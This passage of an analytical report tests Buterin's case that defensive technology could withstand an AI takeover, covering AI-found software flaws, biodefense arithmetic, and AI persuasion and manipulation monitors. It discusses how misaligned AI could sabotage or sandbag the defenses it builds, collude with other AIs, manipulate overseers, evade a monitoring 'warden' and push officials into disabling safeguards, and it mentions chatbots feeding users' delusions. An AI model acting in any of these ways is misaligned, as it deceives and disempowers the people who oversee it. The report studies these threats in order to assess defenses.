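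OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber ability in its safety framework. Because this is the company's own classification, it is weaker evidence about real networks than a public test would be. It still matters for Buterin's condition because OpenAI limits the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Companies are deciding who gets the strongest tools first, and so far they have chosen defenders.

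Attackers have AI as well. Google's security researchers found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A patch reveals where the old flaw was, so everybody who has not yet installed it becomes an easier target on the day it comes out. (AI agents have also broken into real organizations this year, some of them during safety tests.)

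### What early access has achieved for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, before any public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own systems. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150.

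Anthropic also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse their code, and volunteers often maintain them. Fixes for these projects came much more slowly. A message archived by Openwall (2026) records the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws found with Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
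|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week over this period, and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four more years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Anthropic explained in May that many flaws were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get before publication. That explanation no longer applies to the first 1,596. Even if every patch had gone to those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them after more than five months.

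Anthropic said in the May update that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. But at that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average presumably excludes the unpatched ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The backlog partly reflects what the AI sends maintainers. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but real bugs aren't always dangerous. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers scored. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

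In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity reports that the maintainers of the widely used program curl rejected 19 of 34 published findings as not being vulnerabilities. He also counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, against 629 on its dashboard, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. Neither VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, nor Anthropic is a neutral judge. The security writer Bruce Schneier also found something "fishy" about the data and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details.

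Companies do much better with their own code. In three weeks, users of a commercial scanning tool from Anthropic patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday reported in October that Microsoft attributes the increase to AI. So the delay comes mostly from a shortage of people to check, write and test fixes, and it is worst where nobody pays them. Anthropic has since announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits pay for AI, so they will help most if maintainers let AI check and patch some flaws as well as find them.

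Garrity also considers it damning that the number of findings Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. He attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If he is right, this is partly good news. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders benefit when different searchers find the same flaws, because their own searches then uncover more of what attackers know. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, also report that researchers have several times independently rediscovered bugs that AI had already found. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

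But the overlap helps defenders only once people have installed the fix. Until then, attackers with similar tools are likely to know about the flaw too. Browsers can respond quickly. When a researcher proved in October that eight of an Indian company's signing keys were compromised, which would have let anyone impersonate websites, Google's Chrome blocked them within two hours and Mozilla in under three. Other software that trusted the keys lacks such automatic updates and will take far longer.

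Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws found so far. Of about 95,000 that researchers catalogued by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Garrity found that attackers had used 2 of the 442 that he credits to Anthropic. These low counts are less reassuring than they look, because the list leaves out secret attacks and an intruder needs only one flaw. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed.

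### What would show that defense wins where lives depend on it

Most of these counts concern browsers, operating systems and shared code libraries. Buterin's claim is about systems that keep people alive, such as hospital networks, power grids and water plants, whose operators often keep equipment for decades. The firewall maker SonicWall is urging customers to replace an old generation of its products immediately, but a small water utility may not have the money or staff to do so.

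The most direct sign that software favors defense would be that each stronger model finds fewer flaws in the same code. Mozilla's experience so far points the other way. It searched Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, and two versions later Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws. The two searches may have differed in effort, and Schneier denies that Mythos is better at this than other models. But if the comparison is fair, a thorough search with one generation of AI missed most of the flaws that the next could find. Firefox is also unusually well funded and well tested. If Mozilla repeats the search with a much stronger model in 2027 and finds a handful of flaws instead of hundreds, that would be good evidence for Buterin's view.

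Installing a fix also has to become faster than exploiting the flaw. The useful measure runs from when anyone first finds the flaw to when the slowest hospital has installed the patch, because an attacker can choose to target the slowest hospital. In November the US government gave its agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using. Few water utilities could meet such a deadline. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This saves time but requires them to trust the AI that wrote the patch.

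The strongest evidence would come from attacks on realistic copies of these systems while human and AI defenders try to stop them. AISI is moving in that direction by adding active defenses to its simulations. The attacking AI should also be a generation or two newer than any AI the defenders used to secure the system, since a takeover attempt would probably come from an AI stronger than theirs. Buterin would have good grounds for his optimism if such attackers kept failing against the equipment that small hospitals and utilities actually run. But if each new model could break into systems secured with the previous one, software would protect people only while they controlled the newest model.

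## Judging attack against defense in engineered disease

A software company can send every customer a fix for a flaw, but nobody can update the human immune system that way. A pathogen also keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it. For these reasons, many people who worry about AI takeover think defense against engineered disease is hopeless. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries more about biology than about any other way people could misuse AI for destruction. Buterin thinks defenders can do much better and gives numbers to support his view.

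### Three measures that multiply

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when the number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. The number for measles among people without immunity is usually estimated at 12 to 18, and for the first strain of Covid-19 it was roughly 3.

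In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates the combined effect of three measures against airborne disease. Cleaner air, through ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light, would cut transmission fourfold. Sensors that immediately tell people they are infected, so they can quarantine, would cut it threefold. Even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the nose and lungs would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, which he concludes would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, from spreading.

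Multiplying the three factors gives an 18-fold cut, which would bring measles' reproduction number down to between 0.7 and 1. That only just supports his conclusion. With a tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, the number would be between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading.

The factors also apply only to measures that reach everybody all the time. The following arithmetic, which is this report's and not Buterin's, shows the effect of reaching only some exposures (occasions on which one person could infect another). If cleaner air reaches half of exposures, transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent of what it was, which is a 1.6-fold cut instead of fourfold. At the same coverage, instant testing gives a 1.5-fold cut instead of threefold, and stronger immunity gives a 1.2-fold cut instead of 1.5-fold. Together, the three measures cut transmission about 2.9-fold.

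| Share of exposures each measure reaches | Combined cut | Disease that starts at 15 | Disease that starts at 3 | Time for the disease at 15 to grow from 1,000 to 10 million new cases per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15 | 3 | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.04 | 10 weeks |
| 80% | 7.3 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 5 months |
| 90% | 11 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 12 months |
| 100% | 18 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Never |

The table assumes that people mix evenly, that the exposures each measure misses are no riskier than the others, and that the measures overlap only by chance. It also assumes 12 days between rounds of infection, roughly as in measles, and that nobody changes their behavior as the disease spreads.

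The overlap assumption is generous, because the offices and schools that buy good filters will probably buy sensors too. If the same half of exposures gets all three measures and the other half gets none, the measures together cut the reproduction number by a factor of only 1.9, and the disease that starts at 15 stays near 8. On the other hand, people would stay at home and avoid crowds during a deadly epidemic, which would lower the number further.

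Stopping a disease as infectious as measles takes about 97 percent coverage of every measure, which no country is likely to reach soon. For a disease like the first strain of Covid-19, a little over half is enough. Coverage that falls short can still help by slowing the disease. At 90 percent, the growth in the last column takes about a year instead of six weeks, which is about as long as the first Covid-19 vaccines took to reach the public.

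### Cleaner air in real buildings

Buterin's fourfold cut, a 75 percent reduction, is at the top of the range in Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*. The report estimates that ideal use of ventilation, filters and germicidal light in all US public buildings would reduce the spread of respiratory illness by 30 to 75 percent. The median, 52.5 percent, is only a 2.1-fold cut. With the median and full coverage of Buterin's other two measures, a reproduction number of 15 would fall to about 1.6.

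Measured effects on infections have mostly been smaller still. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of filters. The researchers put portable filters in the bedrooms and common rooms of about half of 91 English care homes. Residents of those homes averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. After adjustment, the estimate was 8 percent fewer infections, with a plausible range from 36 percent fewer to 33 percent more. A cut of 75 percent lies far outside that range. The homes usually kept the filters switched on, so lack of use does not explain the result.

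Other trials have given similar results:

- In four Australian care homes, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, alternated periods with ultraviolet units on and off for more than two years. Infections were 9 percent lower with the units on, which could easily be chance. A different analysis, which they added because the trial had run longer than planned, showed a significant reduction of 12 percent.
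- *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care* (2024) reports that 25 percent of residents caught an infection with a purifier in the bedroom and 34 percent without one. With only 135 residents, this too could be chance.
- In 200 American classrooms, filters slightly reduced the variety of respiratory viruses but not children's exposure to them, according to CIDRAP's *HEPA purifiers not tied to less viral exposure in elementary classrooms*.
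- A review, *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026), describes 81 nursing homes that added ultraviolet units to their air conditioning. Covid-19 cases fell afterward, but not significantly.

These results don't measure the reproduction number directly, and they may understate what clean air could do in an emergency. Staff and visitors keep bringing in infections they caught elsewhere, which a care home's filters can't prevent. Carers also work within arm's length of residents, where a filter across the room helps little. Shoubridge and colleagues treated only shared spaces such as corridors and dining rooms. Hay and colleagues ran the bedroom filters on their quietest setting because they thought residents would not accept more noise and cold air, though people facing a plague would probably put up with both.

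The most encouraging figures concern far-UVC, ultraviolet light that seems safe to shine on people and so can disinfect a whole occupied room. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve Danish care homes. The home with lamps in its common rooms had 88 percent fewer hospital-treated infections than the ten homes without lamps.

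That figure would be better than Buterin's, but it is very weak evidence. Each version of the treatment was tested in a single home, and the researchers did not assign homes at random. The second home had lamps in the bedrooms as well, yet its reduction in infections was smaller, at 31 percent, with an uncertainty range that includes no effect. The count also includes urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. The company that makes the lamps is one of the institutions listed for the study. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomized trial.

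*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for another randomized trial of ultraviolet light in nursing homes. Until such trials report results, a fourfold cut from cleaner air is unproven. If the real cut were only 1.1-fold, as the English trial suggests, a disease that starts at 15 would still be at about 3 even if the other two measures worked perfectly everywhere.

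Cost is a smaller obstacle than effectiveness. Hay and colleagues estimate that a filter costs about £240, plus about £90 a year for electricity and replacement parts. Fifteen filters in each of England's 15,000 care homes would cost about £154 million over five years. Far-UVC lamps are getting cheaper, but Founders Pledge's *Are far UVC interventions overhyped* found that they still cost much more than conventional ultraviolet systems and that the ozone they produce needs more research.

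### Detection, masks and vaccines

No comparable trials support Buterin's threefold cut from testing. That cut requires a sensor that detects an infection within hours, even one caused by an unknown pathogen. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they look for known genetic sequences. Buterin therefore relies on sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample of air or sewage and can reveal an unfamiliar virus. He thinks that with enough sequencing, a weapon that spreads quietly, like the one in AI 2027, could hardly reach the whole world without being detected.

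Early detection is more useful when a disease spreads slowly. Suppose sequencing detects a new virus when a round of infections reaches one person in a thousand. With a reproduction number of 15, a single round infects about a fifth of the population 24 days later. With a reproduction number of 1.4, the outbreak peaks about six months after detection, and its largest round infects only about one person in twenty, because growth stops once enough people are immune. Early detection is therefore much more useful in a society that already has clean air, which lowers the reproduction number.

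People must also act on the alarm. A virus that has not yet made anybody ill would look much like the many harmless viruses that sequencing turns up, so officials might hesitate to close a city. People who learn they are infected need food and income while they stay home. Even testing everyone would fall well short of a threefold cut if a third of infected people went to work anyway.

Buterin's calculation leaves out protective equipment, which may be the best-understood defense. US workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted N95 respirator cuts the airborne particles its wearer inhales about tenfold, whatever the pathogen. Nobody wears one while eating or sleeping, but if people wore respirators for 70 percent of exposures, transmission would fall about 2.7-fold, counting only the protection to wearers. Respirators also keep for years in storage, so governments can buy them before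 a threat appears. They would be especially useful to the people who keep electricity, water and food supplies running.

Amodei lists similar defenses, including early detection, air purification, better protective equipment and rapid vaccines, but he writes that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited". Pathogens spread by themselves, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing very large numbers of people. Unless that happens extremely quickly, much of the damage comes first. He concludes that the main protection, for now, has to be preventing attacks, chiefly through AI models that refuse to help and filters that block dangerous answers. He also supports a legal requirement, which the United States does not have, for companies that make DNA to order to check what they are making.

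His argument is strong against vaccines and treatments, which people can only design after they have seen the pathogen. In AI 2027, the attacker releases a dozen pathogens at once, and vaccine makers might need a dozen vaccines. The argument is much weaker against equipment that is already in place, because a filter or a lamp works from the first day of an outbreak and against all twelve pathogens. Whether Amodei or Buterin is right therefore depends on how much transmission such equipment can stop, and the trials so far favor Amodei.

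Buterin expects AI to improve the defenses too. Given the medical progress that AI 2027 assumes, he thinks at least some people would have a wearable device that makes and injects protection against any infection in real time. Such devices would not help if AI became dangerous before medicine had advanced that far.

Governments are not spending as if they expect to need these defenses. BARDA, the US agency that pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, has about $1 billion a year. The administration proposed cutting it by $361 million for 2026, and Congress refused. The health secretary still cancelled about $500 million of BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, which developers can adapt to a new virus unusually quickly. The Defense Department requested $1.6 billion for protection against chemical and biological weapons. At the prices Hay and colleagues give, BARDA's entire annual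 budget would provide filters for about 72,000 buildings the size of a care home for five years, which is fewer buildings than the number of schools in the United States.

### How much AI has helped novices and experts

The balance also depends on how many people or AIs can mount an attack. Amodei argues that ability and motive have so far rarely gone together. People with the skills to cause a plague usually have careers and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skills and the patience. He worries that an AI that coaches anyone through the work would remove that protection. He says Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that AI might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

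The best public test of this is a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks that model the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off.

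Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI found it less useful at the end than near the beginning.

AI did seem to help a little. On the easiest of the core tasks, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and people with AI tended to get further through the steps of every task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. That range includes the doubling that Anthropic's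 figures suggest, but not a tripling. The two sets of measurements cover different tasks, so they need not agree exactly.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out an important effect on the main measure. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one project, so the results may be weak evidence of what a real attacker could do alone. Hong and colleagues also warn against using them to estimate the worst case. The models date from the summer of 2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with newer ones.

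Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Richard Moulange, who worked on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that he and his colleagues had looked for evidence that AI helps novices and had not really found any. They did find evidence that it helps people with intermediate skill, such as doctoral students, who know enough to use good advice but cannot yet do everything themselves. On a written test of virology troubleshooting, specialists answering questions in their own field scored 22 percent, and the best AI of early 2025 scored about 45 percent. The test does not measure hands-on skill, and the lack of it was much of what held the novices back.

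For defenders, this means the number of capable attackers will probably grow gradually, starting with people who already have some training. It also means that much of the difficulty of biology lies in physical work, which would be hard for a misaligned AI too.

### An AI that attacks by itself

Wiblin told Moulange that pessimists think an AI able to take over could make many different pandemic viruses so easily that no added resilience would matter. Moulange replied that "the superintelligence makes a weapon that kills everyone" skips several steps. The AI would need DNA, a laboratory, equipment and people to use it, and defenders can guard each of these. A slightly older and weaker AI might recognize that an order for DNA looks dangerous, even if it could never have designed the sequence.

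Moulange accepts that an AI might get around its lack of hands by manipulating scientists. Many people in the Soviet weapons program, for example, believed they were working on vaccines. Drug companies will also want AI in their laboratories, and he thinks how safe this is depends on how much unsupervised access they give it. His reply is therefore strongest where people still control the laboratories.

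Wiblin himself thought the answer depends on takeoff speed. Biological defenses may be futile against an AI that pulls far ahead within weeks, but if progress is gradual, each extra obstacle makes an attack less promising. He thought the possibility of gradual progress was reason enough to build the defenses. That seems to justify spending money on them, but it offers no reassurance about a sudden takeoff.

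### What the arithmetic leaves out

Buterin says that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, which AI 2027 expects from 2029. Drones have no reproduction number and air filters don't stop them, so defenders would need physical protection in every town. In AI 2027, drones kill whoever survives the pathogens, so a society that relied on half its people surviving the disease would still have to protect the survivors from drones.

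Mirror life would be built from molecules that are mirror images of the ones in all known living things. Nobody has made it. A group of prominent scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI might greatly shorten that time. Existing enzymes might be unable to break down mirror bacteria, which could then multiply without natural limits and, in the worst case, crowd out other life. The scientists stress that much about this is uncertain.

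Buterin argues that neither mirror life nor drones could produce the sudden, clean victory in AI 2027, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. This addresses the speed of an attack but not whether the world could recover from one. Masks and filters would keep many mirror bacteria out of people's lungs, but they would not protect crops, forests or soil. If the bacteria established themselves outdoors and nobody found a way to remove them, a slow catastrophe would be as permanent as a fast one. The best protection is to prevent anyone from making them, which requires controlling laboratories and the AIs that work in them.

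## Judging whether people can resist persuasion and will want defenses

Air filters, patches and laboratory controls work only if people pay for them and keep them running. A misaligned AI that could talk people out of this would not have to defeat the defenses. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin imagines an AI convincing a critical mass of people that they need no protection from it, and that anyone who prepares defenses for their own community is a criminal. An AI might not have to go that far. One commenter on the essay thought it could make preparing for disaster unfashionable and keep people busy with culture wars or some new entertainment.

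### What the leading AI must not control

Apart from secure software, Buterin's defenses depend on local control of physical security and on public information that the leading AI does not dominate. He thinks physical security could end up either local or centralized. Some countries have strongly centralized national police forces, while others leave policing to local bodies. If AI forces governments to rebuild their security systems, their choices in the next few years will decide the outcome. Governments could get lazy and "all depend on Palantir", an American data-analysis company, or they could combine local and open-source technology.

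In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Lukas Finnveden doubted that local AI police in the United States could resist a national AI military. He suggested having several companies supply the AI for different military units. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build forces that would withstand the misalignment of all of OpenBrain's AIs, but he did not expect it to do so. In the race ending, leaders decide in late 2027 that these AIs are aligned, and everything they see afterward seems to confirm it. Extra safeguards would also slow them down against China. The AI would not need brilliant arguments to keep leaders from adding safeguards, because a few years of good behavior would be enough.

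### Fragmented media and a loyal assistant

One of Buterin's two remedies for the information problem is a media world in which no single platform reaches everyone. He thinks the internet is already fragmenting after Twitter's heyday, and he welcomes this although the process is chaotic. This would help much less if the members of every small network asked the same few chatbots for advice. Fragmentation could also make it harder for a country to agree that a threat exists.

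His other remedy is for everyone to run a loyal AI on their own device. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that runs its threat scans on the phone itself. Such apps can check web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors, and he expects fear of scams to create a market for them. He wants anyone facing a superhuman persuader to have "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf".

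### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 people the persuaders tried to persuade had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

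The researchers gave the human debaters strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. For a second attempt, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said in their place.

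| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

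The AI seems to have been more persuasive mostly because it wrote more. It sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

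This suggests a simple defense that doesn't require trustworthy AI. An institution could limit how much text an AI adviser may send its officials and give them time to check each claim. But these limits would protect officials only while AI is no more persuasive per word than a champion debater, and a superintelligence might be more persuasive.

The effects also faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but many people talk to AI every day, and an AI trying to win a vote only has to keep people persuaded until the vote. The stakes in the experiments were also low, so the results are little evidence of how hard it would be to persuade a defense minister to switch off a safeguard.

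Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for. Buterin's condition about public information could therefore fail even if no AI took over the media.

### Testing a personal defender

The closest test of Buterin's personal AI is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with advice from an AI. Some of the advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. Half of the participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. Advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one.

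The warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. In a larger simulation, with AIs playing the users, the warden's ability made little difference. Manipulators succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as themselves. This supports Buterin's hope that the defender can be somewhat less capable than the attacker. But these were all models that anyone can use today, and a much stronger persuader might learn to word its messages so that the warden fails to detect the manipulation.

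Wardens also made people warier of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. An official with such an assistant might be harder to manipulate but slower to act on a real warning.

Other experiments show where the difficulties lie:

- Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, labeled manipulative messages as they appeared. Among 488 people, the labels cut the shift in beliefs by 78 percent. But the labeling tool could read the manipulator's own plan. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with human judges hardly more often than chance would predict, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other.
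- Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used a downloadable model that could eventually run on the user's own device. In a trial with 150 people, simple alerts at the moment of manipulation lowered the share who followed the AI's steering from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. Briefing people beforehand, or making them write a response to each alert, had no clear effect.
- Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed people a short warning that someone may have instructed a chatbot to persuade them. Across 3,208 Americans, this roughly halved the chatbot's effect on political opinions without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

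Buterin accepts that getting such tools to everyone would be very difficult in the time AI 2027 allows, so he would start with the decision-makers. The story's crucial choices all fall within one election cycle.

Suppose an AI tries to win a majority on a committee of ten, like the one that votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and is as likely to persuade each member as the manipulators were in the warden study. If the members decide independently, it wins at least six votes about 76 percent of the time without wardens and 5 percent with them. If any argument that sways one member sways them all, or if they all rely on the same faulty warden, its chance with wardens rises to about 30 percent. Even at 5 percent, an AI that could force ten separate votes would have a 40 percent chance of winning at least one.

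Kokotajlo's objection is that nobody would be able to supply the wardens. The only candidate in AI 2027 is OpenBrain's Chinese rival, whose misaligned AI American leaders wouldn't trust anyway. (Whether the personal AI is itself aligned is a problem for every defense that relies on AI.)

### Yudkowsky's question about delusions

In July 2025, before he had read Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky repeated a general challenge he had posted on X, asking where to find the AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses before the next disaster.

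The question refers to people whose chatbots encouraged delusions, such as having a messianic mission or having brought the AI to life. Experts have not settled whether chatbots cause such episodes or mainly worsen them in already vulnerable people. Scott Alexander roughly estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* that 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 people are affected each year, depending on the definition.

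Part of what Yudkowsky asked for did exist. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. A newer study, *Just the Facts* (2026), reports that belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. But a conspiracy theory is not a delusion, and AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

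*AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Allan Brooks, who recovered from delusions a chatbot had encouraged, partly by asking a different chatbot about the first one's claims. The second chatbot quickly recognized the claims as baseless. But when *New York Times* journalists tested it in longer conversations, they got it to encourage delusions too. A defensive AI may therefore be more reliable when it is new to a conversation than when it has been part of it for weeks.

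OpenAI has mostly tried to prevent delusions by making its models flatter users less. It reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave flattering answers to fewer than 6 percent of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5 percent. That makes new delusions less likely but does not help people who already have them.

In a comment quoted in *AI Craziness Notes*, Yudkowsky questioned whether current models are smart enough to be therapists and suggested that they might do better to steer people toward therapy. If he is right, nobody could have built the tool he asked for in 2025, and AI could do the harm before it could repair the damage. That would support his view that defensive AI does not automatically stay ahead.

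The wardens are a better example of neglect. They required little new technology, since Wachowiak and colleagues used an ordinary commercial model with a written instruction. But their results were published in May 2026, about a year after reports of chatbot delusions became widespread. Wardens, labels and alerts are also still research prototypes, and their makers tested them on paid volunteers, not on people with delusions. Someone who believes a chatbot has chosen him for a mission has little reason to install a program that would contradict it.

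### When nobody is deceived

People can lose control even if no AI lies to them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions have less reason to respond to people's wishes. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens without losing much revenue. The effects reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and political decisions determine who can accumulate wealth. Kulveit and his co-authors think the loss of control could become permanent.

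This process could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, so better alignment with owners would not prevent it. People may also hand over decisions willingly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79 percent followed a chatbot's advice about health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation.

Competition could have the same result even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Suppose that human-run firms produce 90 percent of an economy's output and grow 2 percent a year, while AI-run firms produce the rest and grow 10 percent a year. The AI-run firms would produce more than half of the output after about 29 years, without any human-run firm switching to AI management. If the AI-run firms grew 30 percent a year, it would take about nine years.

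Most of d/acc does little when people hand decisions over to AI, because nobody is attacking. A personal AI could help its user understand a law or bargain with an employer, but it also leads people to delegate more decisions. Buterin's preference for local control is more relevant, since a town that runs its own police and power supply keeps some leverage. It keeps that leverage only if people there still make the decisions, rather than an AI bought by the local authority.

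The most useful kind of resilience here is probably the ability to do without AI. Hospitals and power companies could rehearse running without it, as some already do for computer failures, so that switching it off remains a real choice. Political rules also matter, such as requiring human approval for certain decisions or giving citizens a share of the income from AI. These measures would preserve some of the leverage people now have because they are needed. But they cost money every year, and a firm or country that skips them grows faster, so they are unlikely to last unless competitors accept the same rules.

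## Checking whether the AIs that build the defenses can be trusted

A hospital that can run without AI is safer from a gradual loss of control, but most of d/acc uses AI. AI searches software for flaws, designs vaccines, and could watch an official's conversations for signs of manipulation. Buterin also relies on the second-strongest AI to install filters and lamps in time, which helps people only if that AI is on their side.

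### Sabotage that looks like neglect

In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Abram Demski argued that the defenses in the scenario could not be trusted, because AI develops all of them and the best AIs are allied with one another. If a device would block their takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Another reader, Viliam, imagined an AI that invents an unusual virus and then supplies filters that stop every virus except that one. He allowed that this trick might be impossible, but if it worked, buyers who tested the filters on known viruses would find nothing wrong.

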